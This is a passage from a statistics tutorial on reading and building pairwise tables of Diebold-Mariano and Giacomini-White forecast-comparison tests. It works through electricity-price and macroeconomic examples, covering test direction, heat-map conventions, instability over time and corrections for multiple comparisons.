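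With squared errors, the daily loss can be either the sum of the day's 24 squared errors or the square root of that sum, which Lago and colleagues define for their general formula. The two can rank methods differently because taking the root gives very bad days less weight. Suppose the square roots for two days are 1 and 8 for method A and 5 and 5 for method B. Method A has the lower sum of square roots, 9 against 10, but the higher sum of squared errors, 65 against 50.

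Adding up the hours also hides differences between them. In the Nordic example from epftoolbox, the daily Diebold-Mariano p-value of 0.003 favours the network ensemble but does not show the split between hours described earlier. The networks are significantly better in 14 hours, including all twelve from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. The LEAR ensemble has the lower average loss in each of the first six hours of the day, significantly so in the first two. The smallest of the 24 hourly p-values, about 0.00000006, is for the hour after midnight and favours the LEAR ensemble. Neither ensemble is significantly better in the remaining eight hours.

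The daily result would therefore mislead a company that buys most of its electricity at night. The company could weight the hours by how much it buys, or run a separate test for each hour. But hourly tests for ten forecasts would require 1,080 comparisons in each market, compared with 45 for the daily version, so the daily version is easier to show in a table. Forecasters of monthly inflation do not need to combine errors in this way, because they have only one error per month at each horizon.

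### From the differential to the cell

For each pair, the researcher then subtracts one loss series from the other and runs the test. For the two Nordic ensembles, the difference in mean absolute error is 1.738 − 1.667 = 0.071, or about 1.7 when summed over 24 hours. The daily p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a z-statistic of 2.75, so the standard error of the summed difference is about 0.62.

This Diebold-Mariano formula ignores covariances between days. If differentials on adjacent days had a correlation of 0.2 and those further apart had none, including this correlation in the formula would raise the p-value to 0.010.

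Lago and colleagues instead used the Giacomini-White test for their published tables. They describe the test function as a constant and lags of the differential, but do not give the number of lags. Each lag adds a degree of freedom and may change the p-value, so a reader needs this number to reproduce the tables.

The last step is to place the p-value in the table. In the benchmark's heat maps, a low value means that the column's model is better than the row's, so the daily result of 0.003 would go in the row for the LEAR ensemble and the column for the network ensemble. In the German heat map, the whole row for the 56-day LEAR model is green because all nine other forecasts are significantly better. The column for the network ensemble is green in all five markets.

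The opposite convention would be equally valid, but a reader who assumed the wrong one would reverse every conclusion. epftoolbox's documentation for its Diebold-Mariano heat map correctly says that values near zero favour the column, but it misstates the null hypothesis as the row's forecast being "significantly more accurate". The actual null is that the row's average loss is less than or equal to the column's.

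### Giving the test a direction

Swapping the two forecasts in a Diebold-Mariano test reverses the sign of its z-statistic. For example, 2.75 becomes −2.75, and the one-sided p-value changes from 0.003 to 0.997. In a table of one-sided tests, the p-values in the two cells for each pair of forecasts therefore always add up to one.

The Giacomini-White statistic $T$ has no sign. Lago and colleagues write that researchers can compute two one-sided p-values for this test too, but they give no formula. Software therefore needs its own rule for which of the two cells to colour.

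One possible rule is to multiply $T$ by the sign of the mean differential and use the chi-squared probability of a larger value as the p-value. If the row's forecast has the higher average loss, the cell shows the usual p-value. In the mirrored cell the statistic is negative, and because a chi-squared variable is never negative, the p-value is exactly 1. That 1 results from the rule and adds no evidence for either forecast.

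The worked example from the section on computing the test had 250 forecasts, a mean differential of 0.10 and a $T$ of 7.45. Placing forecast 1 in the row and forecast 2 in the column gives these results:

| Method | Cell | Mirrored cell | False rejections in each direction at the 5% level | False rejections in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided Diebold-Mariano test | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5% | 10% |
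| Giacomini-White test, no sign | 0.024 | 0.024 | No direction | 5% |
| Giacomini-White test, sign of the mean | 0.024 | 1 | 2.5% | 5% |

The error rates in the last row follow from symmetry. Under equal conditional predictive ability, the average products in a large sample are approximately normal around zero, so any set of averages is as likely as the same set with all its signs reversed. The two sets give the same $T$ but favour different forecasts, so half of the false rejections favour each forecast. With a p-value cutoff of 0.05, a signed cell therefore falsely favours a given forecast 2.5% of the time. Diebold-Mariano and signed Giacomini-White heat maps can have different error rates even when they use the same colours.

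The 2.5% rate applies only to the conditional null. Suppose two forecasts have the same average loss, but the last differential strongly predicts the next one. With enough data, $T$ will almost always reject the conditional null, and the sample mean will be positive about half the time. The signed version would therefore wrongly reject in nearly 50% of samples if it were used to test whether the row's average loss is no larger than the column's.

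A small change in the mean differential can also move a low p-value across the diagonal. If the mean product with the lagged differential in the worked example were 0.35 instead of 0.30, a mean differential of 0.01 would give a p-value of 0.022 in favour of forecast 2, and a mean differential of −0.01 would give 0.020 in favour of forecast 1. Both mean differentials are less than a fifth of a standard error from zero, so nearly all the evidence comes from the lagged differential. A claim that one method is better on average needs a separate test that uses a long-run variance.

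The proportion from the decision rule can also be used to choose a direction, but it can disagree with the sign of the mean. Suppose the predicted differential is −0.1 on 80% of days and 0.6 on the other 20%. Its mean is 0.04, which favours forecast 2, but the rule picks forecast 2 on only 20% of days. Printing both numbers would let the reader see such disagreements.

### Checking what the software computes

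epftoolbox includes both the Diebold-Mariano and the Giacomini-White test. A user can find out how a function treats direction by running it twice, with the forecasts in opposite orders. Equal p-values mean that the result has no direction, and p-values that add up to one indicate a one-sided z-test. If epftoolbox's Giacomini-White function uses the sign of the mean, the second run will return 1 whenever the first returns an ordinary p-value below 1. Its heat map would then have the error rates in the last row of the table above.

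A function's name is a poor guide to the hypothesis it tests. In the macroforecast package, the documentation page for *gw_giacomini_white* labels `gw_test` a conditional test, although it computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic. According to the package's main reference page, this keeps the function compatible with older code.

By default, macroforecast's function for running several tests produces a table with separate rows for the Diebold-Mariano and Giacomini-White tests. Both rows use the same statistic, so agreement between them is not extra evidence.

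The package's `conditional_predictive_ability_test` function runs a different test, by Giacomini and Rossi. This test computes Diebold-Mariano statistics over a rolling window of the evaluation period and compares the largest absolute value with the test's own critical value. It can detect that one forecast was better for a while, but it doesn't check whether a variable known at the time would have predicted this.

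The Python package feval includes a multivariate Giacomini-White test for comparing two or more methods. With two methods and conditioning variables, it is the ordinary Giacomini-White test. Without conditioning variables, it becomes a Diebold-Mariano test, so the same function can produce either kind of table. According to its documentation, the tests do not indicate which method is best.

### Colours and alternative layouts

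The heat maps by Lago and colleagues use dark green for p-values close to zero and black for values of 0.10 or more. This draws attention to the low values but gives 0.11 and 0.99 the same colour, so a black cell may mean either that there is no clear difference or that the row's model is much better. If the mirrored cell is green, the row's model is significantly better, and if it is also black, neither model is. One-sided z-tests cannot make both cells green, so a table where both are green shows p-values without a direction.

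A smooth colour scale does not show where the significance level falls. Lago and colleagues call 5% the usual level, but their scale also colours p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. A clear change of colour at the chosen cut-off would make the table easier to read. Small p-values are also hard to tell apart on an evenly spaced scale. For example, 0.0001 and 0.005 differ by a factor of 50, but on a scale from 0 to 0.10 they are only about a twentieth of its length apart. A logarithmic scale or printed numbers would make the difference clear.

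Sorting the rows and columns from the highest average loss to the lowest puts cells that favour the column's model above the diagonal, which makes exceptions easy to find in a single market. With five markets, the order would differ between heat maps, so it is better to use the same order throughout and print the average losses beside the models' names.

To show hourly results, researchers can fill the cells with counts of significant hours instead of p-values. For the Nordic ensembles, the cell that favours the networks would contain 14 and its mirror image would contain 2. These counts show the disagreement between day and night that the daily p-value hides, but not which hours are involved. Errors for different hours of the same day are usually related, so 14 significant hours are not 14 independent pieces of evidence.

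An unsigned test gives the same p-value whichever forecast in a pair is listed first, so one half of a square table would repeat the other. A researcher could use the second half for the mean loss differentials or the proportions from the decision rule, so that one table shows both the p-value and the direction of the difference.

### What the caption must state

The caption to the benchmark's heat maps gives the name of the test, the loss, the meaning of the axes and the limit of the colour scale, but not the test function, the number of days or the rule that determines direction. The table below lists what a reader needs to interpret a heat map without searching the rest of the paper. Its examples are for the Nordic market and assume one lag and a statistic that takes the sign of the mean.

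| Item | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and test | Equal conditional predictive ability, Giacomini-White test |
| Test function | Constant and previous day's loss differential |
| Horizon and variance estimate | One day ahead, no covariances between days |
| Loss | Sum of absolute errors over 24 hours |
| Test period | 27 December 2016 to 24 December 2018, the same 728 days for every pair, 727 after the lag |
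| Estimation | Re-estimated daily on rolling windows, with lengths given beside the model names |
| Axes | A low p-value favours the column's model |
| Direction | Sign of the mean differential; the mirrored cell is set to 1 |
| Colours | Green below 0.10, black at 0.10 or above |
| Multiple comparisons | 45 pairs, p-values not adjusted |

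## What a table's cells and patterns show

A p-value in a pairwise table measures the evidence against equal predictive ability for one pair of forecasts. It does not show how large the difference is, when it occurs or whether it lasts. A reader needs the average losses and a few further calculations to find that out.

### A table for four models

Suppose four models forecast electricity prices for 730 days. The network is a neural network. The ensemble averages the forecasts of several regressions, and the member is one of those regressions. The wind model specialises in days with a lot of wind power. Half of the days are windy, and the forecasters know which ones from the weather forecast. These are the invented average losses:

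| Model | Calm days | Windy days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.060 |
| Member | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.020 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.000 |
| Wind model | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.985 |

The test function is a constant and a windy-day indicator, so each test is a joint test of equal accuracy on calm days and on windy days. Because no day is both, $T$ is the sum of two squared t-statistics, one for each kind of day. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is $e^{-T/2}$.

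Each model's loss has a variance of 1 on both kinds of day and is not serially correlated. The correlation between losses is 0.98 for the ensemble and the member, and 0.5 for every other pair. The variance of a loss differential is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two losses, so it is 0.04 for the ensemble and the member and 1 for the other pairs.

The ensemble's loss minus the wind model's is −0.11 on calm days and 0.14 on windy days. With 365 days of each kind, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{365}$, or 0.052, and the t-statistics are −2.10 and 2.67. Their squares add up to a $T$ of 11.6, which gives a p-value of 0.003. (These calculations measure variances around the means, which makes $T$ slightly larger than the uncentred formula would.)

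In the full table, a low p-value is evidence for the column's model over the row's. The sign of the mean loss differential determines which of the two models the test can favour, so the mirrored cell, where the same models swap row and column, has a p-value of 1.

| | Network | Member | Ensemble | Wind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (1.060) | – | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.0004 |
| Member (1.020) | 1 | – | 0.026 | 0.002 |
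| Ensemble (1.000) | 1 | 1 | – | 0.003 |
| Wind model (0.985) | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

The cell in the member's row and the ensemble's column shows that if the two were equally accurate on both kinds of day, a $T$ at least as large as the one observed would occur in 2.6% of samples. The average losses, which are lower for the ensemble, give the direction of the difference.

Every p-value in the wind model's column is below 0.005, so a heat map would colour the whole column green. The wind model has the lowest average loss of the four models but the highest loss on calm days, so the green column doesn't show that it is the best in all conditions.

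Counting low p-values along the rows is also misleading. The member's row has two and the network's row has one, although the network has a higher average loss than the member on both kinds of day. The counts also depend on which models the researcher included. Five more regressions similar to the member could add five low p-values to the ensemble's column even if the ensemble's forecasts didn't change.

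### Differences on average and differences that change sign

A small p-value can mean that one forecast is better on average, that the better forecast depends on a known variable, or both. The next table separates these cases for the six pairs. Each differential is the first model's loss minus the second's, and the constant-only test checks whether the average differential is zero.

| Pair | Mean differential | p-value, constant only | Calm days | Windy days | p-value, joint test |
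|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member − ensemble | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Ensemble − wind model | 0.015 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Member − wind model | 0.035 | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Network − wind model | 0.075 | 0.043 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| Network − ensemble | 0.060 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Network − member | 0.040 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

The ensemble beats the member by the same amount on both kinds of day, so they differ only in average performance. The joint p-value is higher than the constant-only p-value because the indicator adds a degree of freedom but no evidence. This can hide a real difference. If the t-statistic for the average were 2.2 and the indicator contributed nothing, the constant-only p-value would be 0.028 and the joint p-value 0.089.

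The ensemble and the wind model have nearly the same average loss, and the low joint p-value comes from loss differences in opposite directions. In the earlier worked example, where the p-values were 0.024 for the joint test and 0.11 for the constant alone, most of the evidence also came from a known variable.

The wind model is significantly better than the network on average, and its lead is much larger on windy days. But the network's lead of 0.05 on calm days is less than one standard error from zero, so it may be due to chance. To show that the better forecast changes with the wind, a researcher needs evidence that one forecast is better on calm days and the other on windy days. At the 5% level, only the comparison of the ensemble with the wind model provides this evidence.

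A regression of the differential on the test function gives the same information. For the ensemble and the wind model, the intercept is −0.11 and the coefficient on the indicator is 0.25. The intercept is the predicted differential on calm days. To get the average differential over all days, the researcher adds half of 0.25 to the intercept, because half of the days are windy.

The decision rule would use the ensemble on calm days and the wind model on windy days. Its average loss in the sample would be 0.93, compared with 0.985 for the wind model alone. If the pattern continues on later days, switching between these two models would be useful, even though they are the hardest pair to tell apart by average loss.

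In practice, windy days tend to come in spells, so a test of the average difference between these two models would need a long-run variance.

If the test function contains a continuous variable, such as the last loss differential, a plot of the predicted differentials is easier to read than the coefficients. The rule switches methods wherever the plotted line crosses zero. A line that barely crosses zero may do so only because of estimation error, so a confidence band helps.

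The plot matters because a cell's sign doesn't show how often the rule would have picked each method. One cell in Giacomini and White's 2003 draft compares sequential selection with a random walk for one-month forecasts of US employment, using absolute loss. The p-value is 0.036, and the minus sign means that the rule would have picked the random walk more often. It would still have picked sequential selection in 40% of the months.

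### Large p-values

The network's average loss is 0.06 higher than the ensemble's, with a p-value of 0.27. The 95% confidence interval for the mean differential runs from −0.01 to 0.13. The data are therefore consistent with the network being very slightly better or having a loss 13% higher. A test with low power usually gives a large p-value even when the difference is big enough to matter.

To argue that two forecasts are practically equal, a researcher has to choose in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in both directions. Suppose the limit is 0.05. The interval for the member and the ensemble runs from 0.005 to 0.035, so they are practically equal on average even though the difference is significant. The interval for the network and the member runs from −0.03 to 0.11. Because it extends past 0.05,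 a researcher cannot conclude that these two are practically equal, even though they have the highest p-value in the table.

### Why p-values do not measure the size of a gap

With $n$ forecasts, unit loss variances and no serial correlation, the t-statistic for a mean differential $\bar d$ is

$$t=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}} .$$

For the member and the ensemble, a gap of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.98 give a t-statistic of 2.70. For the network and the ensemble, a gap of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.5 give only 1.62, because the gap is three times as large but the differential is five times as noisy. The network-ensemble comparison would need about 1,070 days to reach 1.96.

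This is why averages of models often look significantly better than their members. A price spike that catches a member by surprise usually catches the ensemble too, so most of the loss cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. What remains is a small difference with little noise. The average also has a built-in advantage. If two members have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the squared error of their average is

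$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2}-\frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}.$$

In every period, the squared error of the average of two forecasts is no larger than the mean of their squared errors. If the forecasts have errors of 3 and 1, for example, their average has a squared error of 4, while the mean of their squared errors is 5. The average can still do worse than the better forecast, which has a squared error of 1 here. But when the two forecasts are about equally good, their average should be slightly but consistently more accurate than either.

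Lago and colleagues describe a comparison of this type, in which averages over several estimation windows significantly beat the best single window. The p-values alone do not show whether the improvement is large enough to justify running several models.

The same problem appears in real data, in Giacomini and White's one-month forecasts of industrial production. Under absolute loss, the predicted loss differences were much larger between the autoregression and sequential selection than between the autoregression and Bayesian shrinkage, but the p-value was higher (0.006 against 0.001).

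A growing gap in accuracy between two forecasts can make the evidence of a difference look weaker. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, compared professional forecasts of current-quarter growth in US nominal GDP with a forecast of zero growth. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' root mean squared error was 0.37, against 1.66 for the zero forecast, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic was −7.27. Adding the first three quarters of 2020, when the economy collapsed and rebounded, raised the errors to 0.59 and 3.77. The professionals' relative advantage grew, but the statistic shrank in magnitude to −1.92, short of the critical value of 2.032.

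A single huge loss differential $D$ dominates both the mean differential and its standard error. It adds $D/n$ to the mean and about $D^2/n$ to the variance, so the standard error is also about $D/n$. As $D$ grows, the t-statistic approaches 1 or −1, however much better one forecast was in that period.

### Why the results may not form a ranking

If forecasts A and B have the same expected loss, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. But the test can fail to reject equal expected loss for the first two pairs and still reject it for A and C, because failing to reject the null is not evidence that it is true.

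Suppose A, B and C have average losses of 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08 over 730 days, with unit variances and correlations of 0.5. The t-statistics are 1.08 for A and B, 1.08 for B and C, and 2.16 for A and C. At the 5% level, only the gap between A and C, which is the sum of the other two, is significant.

The same thing happened in Giacomini and White's one-month forecasts of personal income under absolute loss. The p-value was 0.63 for diffusion indexes against shrinkage and 0.17 for shrinkage against the autoregression, but 0.011 for diffusion indexes against the autoregression. A table that sorted the methods into tied groups would therefore have to put shrinkage with both the winners and the losers.

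Differences in correlation can produce counterintuitive patterns. In the four-model table, the test finds a significant difference between the ensemble and the member but not between the network and either of them, even though the network has the highest average loss of the three. The losses of the ensemble and the member, both regressions, are more closely correlated with each other than with the network's, so the test can detect a smaller difference between them.

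These patterns make it unsafe to turn pairwise results into ranks. A researcher who wants to rank the models should order them by average loss and use the tests to judge how certain each difference is.

### How many of the null hypotheses can be true

The full conditional null limits how many cells in a table can have a true null hypothesis. Under squared loss, two different forecasts satisfy it only if the expected outcome is halfway between them. McCracken applies this to inflation forecasts from three banks. If Morgan Stanley's forecast $f_1$ has equal conditional predictive ability with both J.P. Morgan's $f_2$ and Goldman Sachs's $f_3$, then

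$$E[y_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}=\frac{f_1+f_3}{2},$$

and so $f_2=f_3$. If the first two forecasts are 2% and 3%, a Goldman Sachs forecast of 3.4% would require the expected value to be both 2.5% and 2.7%.

If there is a period in which ten forecasts all differ from one another, the expected outcome in that period can be halfway between any given forecast and at most one other. Each forecast can therefore belong to at most one pair with a true null. Ten forecasts form at most five such pairs, so at least 40 of the 45 conditional nulls are false. With an expected price of 50, the other five nulls could all be true if the forecasts were 49 and 51, 48 and 52, 47 and 53, 46 and 54, and 45 and 55, and if the two forecasts in each pair were also equally far from the expected price in every other period.

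The graph of expected squared loss against the forecast is a parabola with its lowest point at the expected outcome. A horizontal line crosses a parabola at most twice, so at most two different forecasts can have the same expected loss. The same limit applies to expected absolute loss if the outcome can fall anywhere on the scale, because its graph also has a single lowest point and no flat parts.

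The limit does not apply to the daily electricity tables in the previous section, which add up the losses for 24 hours. For squared loss, a day's expected loss depends on the distance between the set of 24 forecasts and the set of 24 expected prices. Many different sets of forecasts can be equally far from the expected prices. With two hours instead of 24, for example, they would lie on a circle around the expected prices. All 45 nulls in a daily table could therefore be true, but it would take a remarkable coincidence for ten models to stay equally far from the expected prices every day.

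Even for a single outcome, the moment conditions that researchers actually test can all hold at once. Suppose each of ten forecasts equals the expected outcome plus its own random error $u_i$. The errors have the same variance and are independent of each other, of the outcome and over time. Given the errors, the expected squared-loss differential between forecasts 1 and 2 is

$$E[d_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=u_1^2-u_2^2 .$$

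The expected loss differential, conditional on all available information, is almost never zero, so the full null is false. But the errors have equal variances, so the differential's unconditional mean is zero. The errors are also independent across periods, so the last differential does not help predict the next one. With a constant and the lagged differential as the test function, both moment conditions therefore hold for all 45 pairs.

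McCracken notes that three banks could easily be equally accurate on average, so a table with 45 large p-values is possible. Such a table means that the tests found no difference related to the chosen variables, but the 45 conditional nulls could still be false.

### Changes over time

Each cell covers the whole evaluation period, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose forecast 1's expected loss is 0.2 higher than forecast 2's throughout the first year and 0.2 lower throughout the second, and the loss differential has a standard deviation of 1 within each year. The expected t-statistic is about 3.8 for the first year and −3.8 for the second, but zero for the two years together.

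Including the lagged differential helps little because a single day's differential is too noisy to indicate which forecast is currently better. The product of neighbouring differentials has a mean of 0.2² = 0.04, and its expected t-statistic is about 1.0. The average of the last 60 differentials is much less noisy, and using it instead raises the expected t-statistic to about 4. The forecaster knows this average in advance, so it is a valid test function.

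The Giacomini-Rossi test mentioned in the previous section, called the fluctuation test, looks directly for periods in which one forecast is better. Its statistic for a window of $k$ consecutive forecasts is

$$F_j=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt k}\sum_{t=j+1}^{j+k}d_t ,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance for the whole period. When each window covers 30% of the sample, the 5% critical value for the largest absolute statistic is 3.01 instead of 1.96, because the test has many chances to find a large value. In the two-year example, a window of 219 days within one year has an expected statistic of about 3.0. The largest of all the overlapping windows will therefore often exceed the critical value. A plot of $F_j$ over time would also show when the lead changed.

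The fluctuation test has less power than the Diebold-Mariano test against constant differences. Iacone and colleagues simulated 80 forecasts from two methods that each observed a predictor with some noise. When the noise variance of one method was twice as large throughout, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected in 93% of samples and the fluctuation test in 66%. When it was four times as large in only the last 20 periods, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected in 55% and the fluctuation test in 88%. Neither test could detect a difference in a single period, even with eight times the noise variance.

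Shorter windows can reveal shorter episodes, but in Giacomini and Rossi's simulations the test's size was distorted when the window was a tenth of the sample. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, developed a version for windows whose share of the sample shrinks as the sample grows. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential, at the true parameter values, is zero in every period. In large samples, the test remains valid with estimated parameters, even if the researcher doesn't know how the forecasters estimated them.

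Their rule of thumb gives a window of 21 days for a 730-day sample. The critical value is about 4, so if the standard deviation is 1, a three-week average must be about 0.9 away from zero to be significant. The test would probably miss the year-long differences of 0.2 in the example, but could detect a large difference that lasted a few weeks. The researcher can plot the rolling average of the differentials with a band around zero to see when the average leaves the band.

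Demetrescu and colleagues applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Typically, the professionals beat autoregressions and no-change forecasts mainly in recessions, and the methods performed similarly in calmer times. A single p-value for the whole period would not show this. An economist who needs warnings of recessions would value the survey much more than its average lead suggests.

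For shocks that last only a period or two, Iacone and colleagues recommend evaluating the shock separately from the rest of the sample. If its date is known, a test by Andrews compares the differential in that period with the distribution in ordinary periods. If the date is unknown, the researcher can check whether the largest squared differential in the later monitoring periods exceeds the largest in the earlier training periods. With 76 training periods and 4 monitoring periods, this happens by chance about 5% of the time, because the largest value is equally likely to fall in any of the 80. Both methods can detect an unusual change in relative accuracy but not a constant lead.

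Researchers can also make a separate table for each period. In *Realized Stochastic Volatility Models with Skew-t Distributions*, Takahashi, Yamauchi and colleagues (2024) compared seven pairs of models for the volatility of share indices. The models in each pair differed only in whether they used volatility measured from prices within the day. In the main sample, this information improved the forecasts for the Dow Jones and the Nikkei 225. For the Nikkei, the Giacomini-White test rejected equal accuracy at the 1% level in all seven pairs. During the COVID-19 period, the improvement was smaller for the Nikkei and disappeared for the Dow Jones.

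A low p-value in one period and a high one in another do not by themselves show that relative accuracy changed. Showing a change requires a direct test of the difference between the periods. Suppose the mean differential is 0.12 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 and 365 days in each. The p-values are 0.02 and 0.13, so only the first year is significant at the 5% level. But the difference between the two means is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.074, which is no evidence of a change.

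## Correcting for many comparisons and choosing a threshold

Every test in a pairwise table can reject a true null hypothesis by chance. The electricity benchmark by Lago and colleagues compares ten models in five markets, which takes 45 tests per market and 225 in total. They describe no correction for that number of tests.

If all 45 null hypotheses in one market were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one rejection at the 5% level would be $1-0.95^{45}$, or about 90%. On average, 2.25 tests would reject. (As explained earlier, the moment conditions that researchers test can hold for all 45 pairs, even where the full conditional nulls cannot.) A table of one-sided Diebold-Mariano tests gives each pair a 5% test in each direction, which raises the chance of at least one false rejection to 99%.

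### Tests that share a model

The tests in a table are not independent, because each of the ten models appears in nine pairs. If one model does well by chance during the test period, it may appear to beat several others.

Suppose ten models are equally accurate, and their losses have the same variance and the same correlation with one another. If two pairs share a model, their loss differentials have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the order of subtraction. Pairs with no model in common have uncorrelated differentials. In a large sample, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 45 two-sided tests of average loss rejects at the 5% level, compared with 90% if the tests were independent.

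The expected number of false rejections is still 2.25, because dependence between the tests does not change the average count. The false rejections therefore come in groups, with an average of 3.6 when there are any, and in a heat map they can form most of a green column. Several low p-values for one model are weaker evidence than the same number of low p-values from independent tests.

### Two rates of error

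The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. With $V$ false rejections out of $R$, it is

$$\text{FDR}=E\left[\frac{V}{R}\right],$$

where the ratio counts as zero if there are no rejections.

The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal if every null in the family is true, because any rejection is then false and the proportion of false rejections is either 0 (if there are no rejections) or 1. If some nulls are false, the false discovery rate is usually lower. For example, if two of a study's 40 rejections are false, the study contains a family-wise error, but only 5% of its rejections are wrong.

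Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argue that the family-wise error rate matters when a single false rejection could make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is a trial that chooses one new treatment from those that significantly beat the standard one. A bank that chooses a new forecasting model this way faces the same risk. When researchers are screening many candidates for further study, a small share of false leads does little harm, so the false discovery rate is more suitable.

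### Four corrections applied to six p-values

Suppose four models give six pairs with p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041 and 0.20. Without a correction, five of the six tests reject at the 5% level. The table shows the limit that each p-value must not exceed under four corrections.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
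| 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
| 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| Rejections | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests $m$, so the threshold here is 0.05/6. Each true null has at most that chance of being rejected, so the chance of any false rejection across the six tests is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

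*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on the Bonferroni correction by relaxing the limit after each rejection. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Here that is the fourth, 0.030, which exceeds 0.05/3.

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence. Suppose $m_0$ of the nulls are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, all $m_0$ are still among the remaining hypotheses, so the limit is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ true nulls has a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm's method rejects everything Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except for quick arithmetic.

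Benjamini and Hochberg's method targets the false discovery rate. Starting from the largest p-value and working down, the researcher compares the $i$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values with $0.05\,i/m$ and stops at the first that is within its limit. The method rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. In the example, the largest p-value, 0.20, is above its limit of 0.05, but the next, 0.041, is below 0.0417, so the method rejects five hypotheses. If the fourth smallest p-value had been 0.035, above its own limit of 0.0333, the method would still have rejected that hypothesis because the fifth smallest is within its limit.

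The limits come from estimating the share of rejections that are false. With a cut-off of 0.041 and six tests, the expected number of false rejections is at most 6 × 0.041, or 0.246. Dividing by the five rejections gives 0.049, just under the target of 0.05. The guarantee applies to the average share over many studies, and the share in any one table may be far higher.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the same procedure works under any dependence if the researcher divides the level by $1+1/2+\dots+1/m$. For six tests this sum is 2.45, and dividing by it leaves only one rejection. For 45 tests the sum is about 4.4.

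The corrections do not always disagree this much. In the previous section's table with the wind model, the p-values were 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003, 0.026, 0.27 and 0.56. Benjamini-Hochberg rejects the nulls with the four smallest p-values, and the other three methods reject those with the three smallest, so only the comparison of the ensemble with its member (p = 0.026) depends on the method.

### Which kinds of dependence each method allows

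Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their method controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a larger p-value for a true null never makes small p-values elsewhere more likely. One-sided comparisons of several normal means with one control meet this condition, but Benjamini and Yekutieli report that it fails when every pair of means is compared. They called it an open question whether the method controls the false discovery rate in that case, although simulations had found that it did.

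Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, points out that the positive-dependence condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that the method seems to work for many distributions that do not meet it. Benjamini-Hochberg is therefore a reasonable choice for a pairwise table, although there is no general proof that it is valid there. The Giacomini-White statistic adds another difficulty because it has no sign, and Benjamini and Yekutieli also left open how far the result applies to two-sided tests.

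A researcher who wants a guarantee can use Holm's method and avoid the large loss of power that comes with Benjamini-Yekutieli. Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence, and therefore also the false discovery rate, which is never larger. In the example it rejects three hypotheses, while Benjamini-Yekutieli rejects one. With 45 tests, Benjamini-Yekutieli has more lenient limits than Holm's method only from the fifth-smallest p-value to the 41st, so it is the better choice when many models really differ. The researcher has to choose between the methods before seeing the results, because running both and reporting the one with more rejections loses the guarantee.

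Newer versions recover some of the lost power. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, developed a closed Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure that never rejects fewer hypotheses than the original. On a standard set of 34 p-values, it rejected eight at the 5% level, while the original rejected six. On the same data, Goeman's closed Benjamini-Hochberg procedure rejected 12, while the original rejected 11. The closed version can reject more because the original is stricter than necessary when many nulls are false. If half the nulls are true, the original holds the false discovery rate to 2.5% instead of 5%.

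Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix inaccurate p-values. The Wald test rejects true nulls too often at long horizons, and the corrections rely on even smaller p-values, far in the tail of the chi-squared distribution, where the approximation can be poor.

### Adjusted p-values in the cells

Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggest that Holm's method is less popular than it deserves because statisticians present it as a rule for rejecting hypotheses rather than as an adjustment to p-values. To make the adjustment, a researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by 6, the next by 5 and so on, then raises any result that is smaller than the one before it to match that one. The six p-values become 0.006, 0.040, 0.048, 0.090, 0.090 and 0.20. The researcher can print these in the table and compare each directly with 0.05.

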